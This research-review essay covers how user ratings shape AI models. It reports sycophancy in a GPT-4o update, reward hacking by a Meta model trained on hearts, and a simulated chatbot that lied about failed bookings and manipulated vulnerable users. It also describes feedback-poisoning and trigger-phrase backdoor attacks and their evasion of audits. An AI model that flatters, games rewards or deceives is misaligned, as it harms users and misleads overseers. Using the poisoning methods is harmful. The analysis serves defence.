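Scale AI sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that can rank models separately for different groups of users. The voters are contributors on Scale's Outlier platform. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that they vote unpaid and get free access to leading models. Scale occasionally asks them to compare two answers during an ordinary chat, but they can skip the comparison or opt out entirely.

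Scale therefore knows who its voters are, but they still choose whether to vote. They have to decide before they see the two answers, so they can't vote only when one answer annoys them. Users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of all battles, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the results.

In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) calls the rankings representative of a global user base. Scale AI reports that 89% of the voters have a college education, 58% are aged 18 to 34 and only 7% are 55 or over. The voters are therefore unrepresentative of the general public, though perhaps less so of people who use chatbots at work.

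Gu reports that ChatGPT led alone in Europe and tied with Claude for first place on the other continents. Gemini joined them at the top in Africa and Oceania, and among users over 50. All three groups are small, and Oceania has only 2% of the users. Showdown treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap, so groups with fewer votes will have more ties even if everyone has the same tastes. The result for users over 50 is more believable than the other two because HUMAINE also found that Gemini did better among older users.

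Occupation seems to matter too. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 battles and found that users' professions strongly affected which models they preferred. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, took job titles from users' résumés and had a language model sort them into 12 groups. Tasks also varied by profession, with lawyers mostly wanting help with drafting, and scientists and engineers wanting help solving problems. The researchers argue that profession affects preferences beyond its effect on the topic of the prompt.

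Outsiders can't easily check these results, because Scale doesn't share the votes behind its rankings. It also promises not to sell similar data collected in the previous 60 days, which should make the leaderboard harder to train for. PRISM and HUMAINE have published their data.

### Complaints that find real errors

A complaint from an atypical user can still be correct. If one person correctly points out that a command in an AI's answer would delete the wrong files, the answer is wrong for everybody.

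Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether written feedback helps models correct such errors. They used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, with four versions of each answer. One kind of error left out a crucial detail, such as the part of a database command that limits it to inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. Gemini and a second model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback, which Gemini had also written. The table shows how often they fixed the error:

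| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a small model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong with it | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A thumbs-down gives a model about as much information as the feedback in the second row, which produced only about a third of the gain from a full explanation. In 1,000 real conversations, users' own complaints raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

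The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the answers revised with and without feedback. They looked at cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error. With planted errors, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 81% when Qwen had. In the real conversations, those figures fell to 34% and 54%. Ties counted as misses.

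The results are more reliable for planted errors than for real complaints. An AI model also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its agreement with human checkers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. In some of the real cases, the judge may have been right to reject an answer that the researchers counted as fixed.

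Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this weakness in AI judges explains why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found complaints too noisy to be much use. That study used a reward model to compare the revised answers. A developer that tests user feedback the same way could throw away corrections that neither its chatbot nor its judge would have found alone.

Not every complaint contains such a correction. The researchers' filter kept only 48% of the real complaints, and removed those that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The researchers gave the feedback to models that were revising a single answer. They expect it to help in training too, but did not test that.

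## What models learn from users' ratings

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can turn their slight preferences into constant habits. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely at every step. If cheerful answers get a few more thumbs-up than plain ones, the chatbot may be cheerful nearly all the time after thousands of steps, even though a company might think the difference in ratings too small to matter.

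### How a small bias grows

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are cheerful and half are plain, and users choose the cheerful one 52% of the time when the two are equally good. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives cheerful answers a lead of ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for straying too far from the way it wrote before this training. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, then

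odds of a cheerful answer after training = odds before training × e^(0.08/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the chatbot is cheerful 52% of the time, which matches the users' choices. With β at 0.1 it is cheerful 69% of the time, and with β at 0.02, 98%.

Developers train models on users' ratings because training would enlarge a 52% preference for correct answers. It would enlarge a preference they don't want in the same way, because the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two.

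*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this reasoning to sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training pushes the chatbot toward or away from agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among its original answers. At first, training increases agreement if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than the rest. This can happen even if users don't like agreement itself, for example when they reward warmth and agreeing answers tend to be warmer.

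The analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so a shortage of votes can't explain the bias. The paper considers it fairly easy to reduce agreement by penalising it, if it can be detected reliably. It is less clear whether a developer can do this without losing the benefits of training on preferences.

Thumbs ratings add another problem because a reward model trained on them predicts clicks rather than satisfaction. In the earlier example, 8,000 of 10,000 users were satisfied, and 1% of those gave a thumbs-up, for a total of 80. Satisfying everyone would raise the total to 100. Getting the satisfied users to click twice as often would raise it to 160 without satisfying anyone new. Training rewards both changes, but in this example it rewards the second more.

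### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to use these ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Others involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use what a person said in earlier conversations.

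Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had discussed as a risk but did not test for in its launch process. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

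The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. If training on thumbs ratings had made the model flatter users to get a thumbs-up, the same kind of rating would have made the update look successful in the test.

After the full release, OpenAI monitored early usage, including user feedback, and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which helped reveal the fault, may also have contributed to it.

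OpenAI's explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy became more cautious within days. In the first of two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes might have combined to cause the problem. It believed that these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

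This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but OpenAI didn't prove it. Testing it properly would require retraining the model without the thumbs signal, keeping every other change, and comparing sycophancy in the two versions. OpenAI reported no such experiment, and it didn't publish the weight of the thumbs signal or the results of the A/B test. The first post also mentions adjustments to the model's default personality, which could have made it more flattering even without users' ratings.

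OpenAI promised to change its launch process. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It would also give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the first post, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

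### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta published much more detailed results in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a version of Meta's assistant on "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of replies get one.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to return visits. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user gave a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of the user still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that hearts measure the quality of answers, since people who like a chatbot are likely both to send hearts and to come back.

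They then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though nearly all users who liked a reply must have left no reaction. The reward model learned the features that distinguished the rare replies with hearts, including a warm tone and a friendly goodbye. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

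However, it was very good at predicting hearts. The team scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. A company could use such a score to identify an update that users will dislike before releasing it, though Han and colleagues advise combining it with checks on helpfulness and accuracy.

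For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three had rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, both based on hired annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then gave each version to a random group of users, with at least a million prompts per group.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
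|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise is large in relative terms, but hearts went only from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The other 99.9% of replies give no direct evidence about what users thought. The 95% interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

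Han and colleagues express the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because only differences between scores matter. Under the helpfulness reward model, differences of 0.07 and 0.25 suggest that the version without hearts would be preferred about 52% and 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it fits poorly with the paper's claim of a 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

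The versions trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the highest weight also showed reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without making the improvement it was meant to represent. For example, it replied to a user's gibberish by saying goodbye, and did the same when the user typed more.

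In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, probably because people often send a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The goodbyes may not have caused the hearts, but training still made goodbyes nearly four times as common.

The training method is part of the reason. At each step the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and the software trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are cheerful and all are equally good. A reward model with even a tiny preference for cheerfulness would pick a cheerful answer 94% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four would be cheerful.

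### Four biases in users' reactions

A later project at Meta used reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users chat with these characters for company and entertainment, so Meta aimed to make the conversations engaging. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. The team also built models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would click thumbs-up, send a heart or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

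The models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversations mostly agreed with the reward model based on annotators. Even so, Nie and colleagues judged the models of user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because they had four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often don't rate a question that clarifies what they want, but do rate the final answer. A chatbot trained on those ratings would give long answers when it should ask.
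- **Ending bias.** Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. The reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the answer.
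- **Confounding context.** If the user already sounded happy earlier in the conversation, the reward model predicts a good rating for whatever comes next.

The last two can make a reward model look better than it is. The love model from 2025 scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time. But the two replies came from different conversations, so some of that success may have come from detecting which users were already happy. Training a chatbot requires judging which of several answers to the same person is best, and the user's earlier mood doesn't help with that.

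Users' activity rose with seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public. Meta measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters during a week-long test, and depth, which is how active those users were. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its answers above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. When the public tried version 12, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model overrated. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

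They cite both the four biases and the failure of version 12 as reasons not to use user signals as a direct reward. The biases support that decision better, because their account of version 12 describes over-optimisation of a reward model in general and doesn't separate the effect of users' reactions from that of the annotators' choices. Version 12 also used many more emojis, but so did version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%.

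The team kept two of the signals, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation, for ranking candidate answers. Existing models write several answers to a real prompt, and software scores them using these signals along with the annotator-based score. The best answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits the damage because the software chooses only among answers that existing models already produce, and the chatbot doesn't keep adjusting itself to raise its scores.

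Ranking isn't safe in itself, though. The 2025 version that kept saying goodbye also learned from the best of four answers, over about 10,000 steps, on a set of prompts where predicted hearts were the only score. The later method seems safer mainly because user signals have less influence and the team watches for win rates that are too high.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

The average rating can also hide what a chatbot does to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in a simulation before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

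The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the other three, users asked for a booking that would fail, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, played down the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

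The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and sound advice to nearly everyone else. Ratings favour this behaviour because a chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases only 98% of users. If it can tell the two groups apart, it pleases them all, and its developer sees approval rise to 100%.

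In the main version of this test, the description of each user hinted at whether the person was gullible or independent, which made the groups easy to separate. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without those hints. They also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather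 at their destination.

The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers used a language model to determine what each user would reward, and they call one of their four set-ups unrealistic. They argue that their results matter if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers.

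Later evidence from real products supports that condition more than it supports the targeting. OpenAI described a version of GPT-4o that was too agreeable in general, and Meta's model said goodbye too often to people who were in no evident danger. Neither company reported a test of whether its model treated vulnerable users differently. Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude is the most direct evidence on whether vulnerable users reward harmful answers.

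### Thumbs-up for harmful conversations

For the main part of *Who's in Charge?*, the researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", their term for a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. In severe cases, Claude had agreed with a user that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them, or had written all of a user's romantic messages for them to copy.

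A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. When Claude did distort a user's view of reality, it was most often by agreeing with what the user already believed.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. According to The Decoder, the pattern reversed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened.

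The reversal is encouraging, but it isn't a reliable way to correct a training signal. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down. Others may have regretted what they did without coming back to say so.

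Subject matter may explain part of the higher approval. Personal conversations carry more of these risks and may attract more thumbs-up whatever the chatbot says, just as hearts at Meta cluster in personal chats. The study shows that a developer who rewarded every thumbs-up would reward some harmful answers, but not that training on ratings caused those answers.

A reward model with broader aims was also an unreliable safeguard. The researchers used prompts written for the test to evaluate one that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with the greater risk of disempowerment.

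### Users compared with hired raters

Developers could rely on hired raters instead, but these raters also make errors. Han and colleagues point out that they follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people using the product. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on hired raters' judgements learned to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions.

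Raters who judge other people's conversations are harder to manipulate individually than users are. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only reinforce tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves during a conversation, and the chatbot can adapt to it. Raters lose this advantage if they chat with the model themselves, as some of Meta's annotators did.

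Nie and colleagues preferred using annotators because this let them control the quality of the data. For example, they could drop pairs in which one answer was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to judge answers by length or emojis. Annotators still often disagreed about which answer was more engaging. When three of them judged each pair, a reward model trained on their choices matched a randomly chosen annotator only 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 59% before this training. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to between 71% and 73%.

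The annotators' judgements also went out of date quickly. Reward models trained on earlier batches predicted only 50% to 55% of annotators' choices in later live chats, where random guessing would predict 50%. Another reward model favoured English answers to users who wrote in Hindi, and the team had to collect extra comparisons to correct it.

Some biases come from the training conversations rather than from the people who rate answers. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in those conversations, so a developer has to clean the prompts as well as the ratings.

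Users' ratings also have advantages. They cost almost nothing, come from the people the product is for, and don't have to come in pairs. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons and kept one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The experiment tested the format of thumbs ratings but not the effect of their selection bias, because every answer in it had a label.

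To fix the endless goodbyes, Han and colleagues propose counting predicted hearts only for answers that the annotator-based model already rates as helpful, instead of adding the two scores together. A goodbye at the end of a conversation would pass that test, but one in response to gibberish probably would not. They left this approach for later work.

Neither kind of rating covers what happens after the conversation ends. OpenAI wants to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues suggest training on whether users come back, though they warn that this is much harder to predict from a single answer. Users may also come back without having benefited. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who consulted Claude compulsively about medical, legal and family matters, in some cases while avoiding other sources of help. A measure based on return visits would count them as satisfied.

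## Hostile users in the training data

Users can give false ratings in a chat product to try to change the chatbot's answers to other users, which researchers call feedback poisoning. Leaderboard fraud affects which model people choose but doesn't change the models, and a site can undo it by deleting the votes and recalculating. A company that has trained on false ratings has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

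Poisoning feedback is easier than leaderboard fraud in one respect, because the user already knows whose model she is rating. But she may wait months for an update without knowing whether the company used her ratings, while a leaderboard manipulator can see a rank rise within days.

### From a false rating to a changed model

Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a certain brand of vitamins could give a thumbs-up to replies that mention the brand and a thumbs-down to replies that don't. The company may discard some of these ratings, and it mixes the rest with other users' ratings and hired annotators' comparisons. But false ratings make up a larger share of user feedback when few users leave honest ones. If users rate 0.6% of replies, as Google's programmers did, a million replies bring in 6,000 honest ratings, and adding 600 false ones would make 9% of the total false.

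The reward model then learns from the whole pool. Honest ratings on the same subject count against hers, so her share of the ratings on that subject matters more than her share of the total. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 comparisons, but only 100 are between answers with and without the brand, and 80 of those favour the answer without it. Adding 70 false votes for the brand would put it ahead by 90 to 80, though they would make up only 0.07% of the pool.

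Finally, the chat model trains on the reward model's scores. Training can only reinforce answers the chat model produces, so if the model never mentions the brand, there is nothing to reward. Rewards for accuracy and the penalty for straying from the original model may also work against the attacker. *RLHFPoison* (2023), an early study of poisoned reward models, found that this indirect route made poisoning less effective.

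Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Hostile votes still lose part of their effect with this method. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured negative remarks about AI. Both models learned the preference, but on new prompts one made such remarks 30% of the time and the other 7%.

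### One user's ratings in a simulated product

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much a hostile user could do without special access. Their simulated user could write prompts and rate replies, but could not edit the replies or add anything else to the training data. The user got the model to produce a false statement in some of its replies and gave those replies a thumbs-up.

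The researchers mixed her ratings with ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hers. They then tested the model on questions with two prepared answers and on open questions:

| What the false ratings promoted | Chose the bad answer out of two | Gave it to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 65% | No clear effect |
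| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time for the animal and 34% for the news. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 53% for insecure code is weak evidence of a preference. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the poisoning.

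The results for open questions matter more, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. For the animal and the news, even 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000 had no clear effect. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to promote because the model already knew how to write it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ratings can change a model's habits than that they can teach it new facts.

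The hostile user's limited access greatly weakened the attack. When the researchers put the false statements directly into the training data as answers to ordinary questions, the model repeated them in 93% of its answers to open questions. The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, the hostile user's ratings had an effect of only about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, though the paper calls this comparable to the main results.

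In the news experiment, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time even when the 100 false ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. If that held for large products, more honest feedback would give little protection. But the ordinary ratings came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, so probably few of them concerned the same news. In a real product, other users may rate answers on the same subject.

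Two hundred ratings is also a lot for one person. The 372 programmers in Google's study gave about that many in total over nine weeks, so a company that looked for unusually active raters should notice her.

### How much false data a reward model tolerates

In a reward model, as on a leaderboard, random errors narrow the gaps between scores but mostly leave the order unchanged. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a share ε of the votes is reversed at random. Then

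recorded share for A = 0.8 × (1 − ε) + 0.2 × ε

If a fifth of the votes are reversed, A's recorded share falls from 80% to 68%. Its lead in reward under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the votes are reversed.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this effect by reversing up to half of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the results. Reversing about 16% of the comparisons halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy at picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

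The effect also depended on which comparisons were reversed. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons that were closest, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest winners.

Deliberate poisoning can work with much less data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the pairs in a data set so that the preferred answer mentioned a certain brand or political subject whenever the prompt contained a particular phrase. They trained 22 models on data altered this way. When the prompt contained the phrase, the rate of mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in the least affected model and 82 points in the most affected.

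Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the average rise was 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion and 54 for the 32-billion. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally, which would make the change hard to find.

The 3% figure from Fu and colleagues can't be used as a danger threshold for thumbs ratings, because they assumed that the attacker could rewrite the preferred answers, which an ordinary user can't do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker may have to add many preference pairs to mislead this kind of training.

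### Sincere users who exaggerate

A user who means no harm can still gain by rating dishonestly. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, 60% of voters preferred A to B and B to C, but B ranked first. If those voters had claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would have fallen to 40% and A would have ranked first with 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that raters have this incentive because a reward model also ranks answers roughly by Borda count.

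Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters that works equally well for two groups of users. Suppose one group cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The company can train its chatbot to write in a balanced style or a technical one, and it chooses the style with the higher total satisfaction:

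| Style | Detail group | Warmth group | True total | Total if the detail group exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Technical | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If everyone is honest, the company chooses the balanced style. But if the detail group pretends to dislike warmth as much as it likes detail, its reported satisfaction with the balanced style drops to zero, and the company chooses the technical style. The detail group gains 0.25 and the warmth group loses 0.5.

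A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most about 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or about half if each of the two groups counts as one rater.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If three or more outcomes can win and the result doesn't depend on chance, the only strategyproof rule is to follow the same voter every time. Suppose the company always follows the detail group, which rates style X at 1 and style Y at 0.99. The warmth group rates X at 0 and Y at 1, and nobody likes a third style, Z. The company chooses X, which has a total rating of 1, even though Y has a total of 1.99.

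This is a worst case, and many sets of preferences would lead to a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that raters care about the final model and that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and warmth. Real preferences are more complicated, but a method for real users would have to handle these simple ones too.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by assuming that a developer can adjust each feature of the model independently. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, then uses the median weight instead of the average. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the model with the best worst-case result.

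Suppose five raters give length weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average and the median are both 1. If the rater at 3 reports 30 instead, the average rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating when the median is used.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. Most users of a chat product give far too few ratings for this to work.

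A median can also fail to reflect a large minority's preferences. If 60% of raters give length a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1. The company would train for short answers, even though long ones would give higher total satisfaction. The paper's proof that the method approaches the best result relies on the median ending up close to the average, which doesn't happen here.

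### Limits, filters and audits

Neither the median nor a limit on ratings per account protects against someone who controls most of the accounts. Login and bot checks like Arena's make accounts harder to get, but a determined group can still acquire many. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to one coordinated campaign, which aimed to copy the model behind ChatGPT, not to poison its feedback. If each of those accounts gave one rating, their ratings would outnumber the 6,000 honest ones in the earlier example, and no single account would look unusually active.

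A company can also judge ratings by the user's record. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a paper on Meta's public chatbot, tested such filters on a mixture of helpful users and trolls. When half the users were trolls, filtering by record alone had an error rate of 23%. Judging the examples individually as well cut this to 12%, compared with 5% when there were no trolls. But someone who rates honestly on every subject except one would still have a good record.

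In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposes asking several users to rate each answer and using their patterns of agreement to work out the correct label. In his experiments, this method was accurate even when most of the users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. But in a chat product, usually only one person sees each reply, so the company would have to show private conversations to other users or restrict the method to prompts it could share.

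Another approach changes the training itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that corrects for a known share ε of reversed labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(labels as recorded) − ε × loss(labels reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. When ε is zero, it is the ordinary DPO loss. When ε is one half, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information. The correction works on average if errors are random, but hostile users concentrate their false ratings on one subject, where the true error rate may be far above ε.

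Holding new feedback for a few weeks before training seems more useful than reading a random sample of it, because the company has time to find fraudulent accounts and remove their ratings. If a million ratings include 100 false ones, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any of them. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) warns that more than 20% of the labels in preference data may be wrong, so a reviewer could have to tell one false rating apart from 200 honest mistakes.

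An audit would do better to look for sudden bursts of ratings on one subject. It could also flag replies that merely repeat text from the user's prompt, because a hostile user has to get the model to say what she wants before she can reward it. Discarding all such replies would be a mistake, because honest users also get them, for example when they ask a chatbot to proofread a letter.

The company could also train one model with the new feedback and one without it, then compare their answers. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the difference. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned reward models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons. Wu's statistical tests detected a 10% error rate but required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Carefully checked comparisons from hired annotators might serve as that reference.

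Even large accidental errors can go unnoticed. According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback affected the choice of preferred answer in nearly half of its examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data months after release.

### Whether anyone has done it

There seems to be no public case of false ratings changing a deployed chatbot, but people have tried to corrupt chatbots in other ways. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a companion to the BlenderBot 3 work, cites earlier users who tried to teach a public chatbot bad behaviour.

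The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Companies don't publish the ratings they train on, and planted behavior could look like an ordinary fault. If a chatbot began to write insecure code more often, its users couldn't tell whether the cause was hostile ratings, honest but careless ones, or bad examples elsewhere in its training data. The company could investigate only if it had recorded which ratings went into each update and which accounts submitted them.
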